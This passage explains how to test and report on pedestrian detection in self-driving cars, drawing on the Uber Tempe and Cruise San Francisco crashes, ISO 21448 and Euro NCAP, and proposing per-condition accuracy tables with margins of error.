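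By the time the system recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid the collision within its limits. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would cause sudden, unnecessary manoeuvres. If the collision was still unavoidable after the delay, the system was designed only to begin slowing the car gradually, not to brake as hard as it could to make the impact less severe.

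Uber relied on a human operator to prevent such crashes, but the operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB names her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking system during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the crash, the system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real benefit might have been smaller.

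The wrong labels started the failure but explain only part of the harm. A different tracker, a different braking policy or an attentive operator could probably have prevented the death or made the impact less severe.

Scoring single pictures would not have shown how much label changes matter. A classifier that examines ten frames a second and labels 95% of them correctly makes an error about every two seconds on average. In a system like Uber's, each error could erase the record of an object's movement, so the tester should also report how long a label stays correct.

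Uber's test cars had already travelled the route about 50,000 times, but that record was also limited evidence that they would avoid a pedestrian. If all those trips had used the same software and none had hit a pedestrian, the rule of three would put the rate of such collisions below about one in 17,000 trips. But that rate depends heavily on how often people cross in front of the car, so it does not show how likely the car is to hit someone who does.

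Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is the company's own claim about a case it had studied closely, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

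### A woman under a car in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her too, then moved forward and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the taxi made three errors after the impact, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The taxi failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got its own position wrong. As a result, it drove on when it should have made an emergency stop.

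The first impact is harder to blame on a recognition failure. Fox Business reports that Exponent concluded the taxi could not have predicted the accident. The taxi's sensors detected the other car hitting the woman, and the taxi slowed very slightly just before it hit her.

Losing track of her after that is more like the failures seen with partly hidden objects. A person under a car is an extreme case of occlusion, and probably a very rare one in training pictures. But the taxi could have stayed where it was without recognising her in that position, because it had just registered a collision involving a pedestrian in front of it. A rule to remain stopped after any contact that followed such an event could have prevented the dragging, though it would also make some taxis block traffic after harmless bumps.

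A test for this kind of error would do better to show a person in full view, then partly hidden, then out of sight, and check at each stage whether the system still takes the person into account. A paired test with still pictures would reveal little about such errors.

The evidence is less independent than in the Tempe case. Cruise hired Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel after California had suspended its driverless permits. The state said, among other things, that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The legal scholar Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors. The safety researcher Koopman (2024) reports that the published technical analysis is redacted. Outsiders cannot fully check Exponent's account, though none of this shows that it is wrong.

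### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when no part of the vehicle has broken. The Tempe crash was one example, since the driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Under the standard, developers are expected to identify conditions that can trigger dangerous behaviour, including those that limit what the sensors can detect. They must also provide evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, both from dangerous scenarios they already know about and from those they have yet to discover.

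Pairwise tests and worst-case searches suit known dangers, because testers need a list of factors to vary. Random sampling on real roads can reveal some of the unknown dangers. ISO 21448 does not set a minimum accuracy for detecting hazards such as a half-hidden pedestrian. Developers have to justify their own criteria, so two companies can follow the standard and still test very different scenes.

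Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars, uses more specific tests. In one, a child-sized dummy runs into the road from behind parked cars. Every car is tested with the same arrangement, so the comparison is fair. But manufacturers know the arrangement in advance and can design for it, so a good result is weaker evidence that the car would recognise a child coming out from behind a hedge.

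In its report on the Tempe crash, the NTSB objected that US federal guidance gave no way to evaluate an automated driving system. NHTSA (2020), the US road safety regulator, lists the recommendations it received as a result, one of which concerned safety self-assessments by companies that test such systems. A self-assessment's usefulness depends on what it must contain, and a single accuracy figure would not be enough.

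### What a test report should state

A report should break down the results by how much of the target was hidden and how much clutter surrounded it. The table does this for the 500 scenes in the earlier example, with invented figures that again give 77% overall.

| Condition of the target | Number of targets | System right (%) | People right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully visible, nothing close by | 200 | 97 | 99 |
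| Fully visible, other objects close by | 100 | 85 | 98 |
| Partly hidden, nothing close by | 100 | 76 | 90 |
| Partly hidden, other objects close by | 100 | 30 | 82 |

Readers can use this breakdown to estimate accuracy in their own settings. In a crowded warehouse, for example, half the targets might be partly hidden with other objects close by, and the rest split evenly among the other three conditions. Expected accuracy would then be 58%, assuming that targets within each condition are about as difficult in the warehouse as in the test.

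Human accuracy shows how much of the loss a better system could avoid. People name 82% of the targets in the hardest condition, so most of the system's errors there do not come from missing information. If people had named only 35%, another camera might be the better remedy. The report should also state what question people answered and how long they had to look.

Each condition also needs enough targets. With 100 targets, the 30% in the last row has a margin of error of about nine points. For a system that acts on its answers, the report should include false alarms as well as misses, because developers may respond to false alarms by making the system slower to react, as Uber did. The report should also state the software version and whether the tester chose scenes at random, by covering pairs or by searching for failures.

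Beery and colleagues' results with camera traps showed that the number of sites matters as much as the number of pictures. The test report should therefore state where and when the tester collected the scenes, and whether any training pictures came from the same places. Suppose a system performs acceptably at all ten sites in a test. Even if those sites were a random sample, the system could still perform unacceptably at up to 26% of all sites (the upper 95% confidence limit), however many pictures came from each of the ten.
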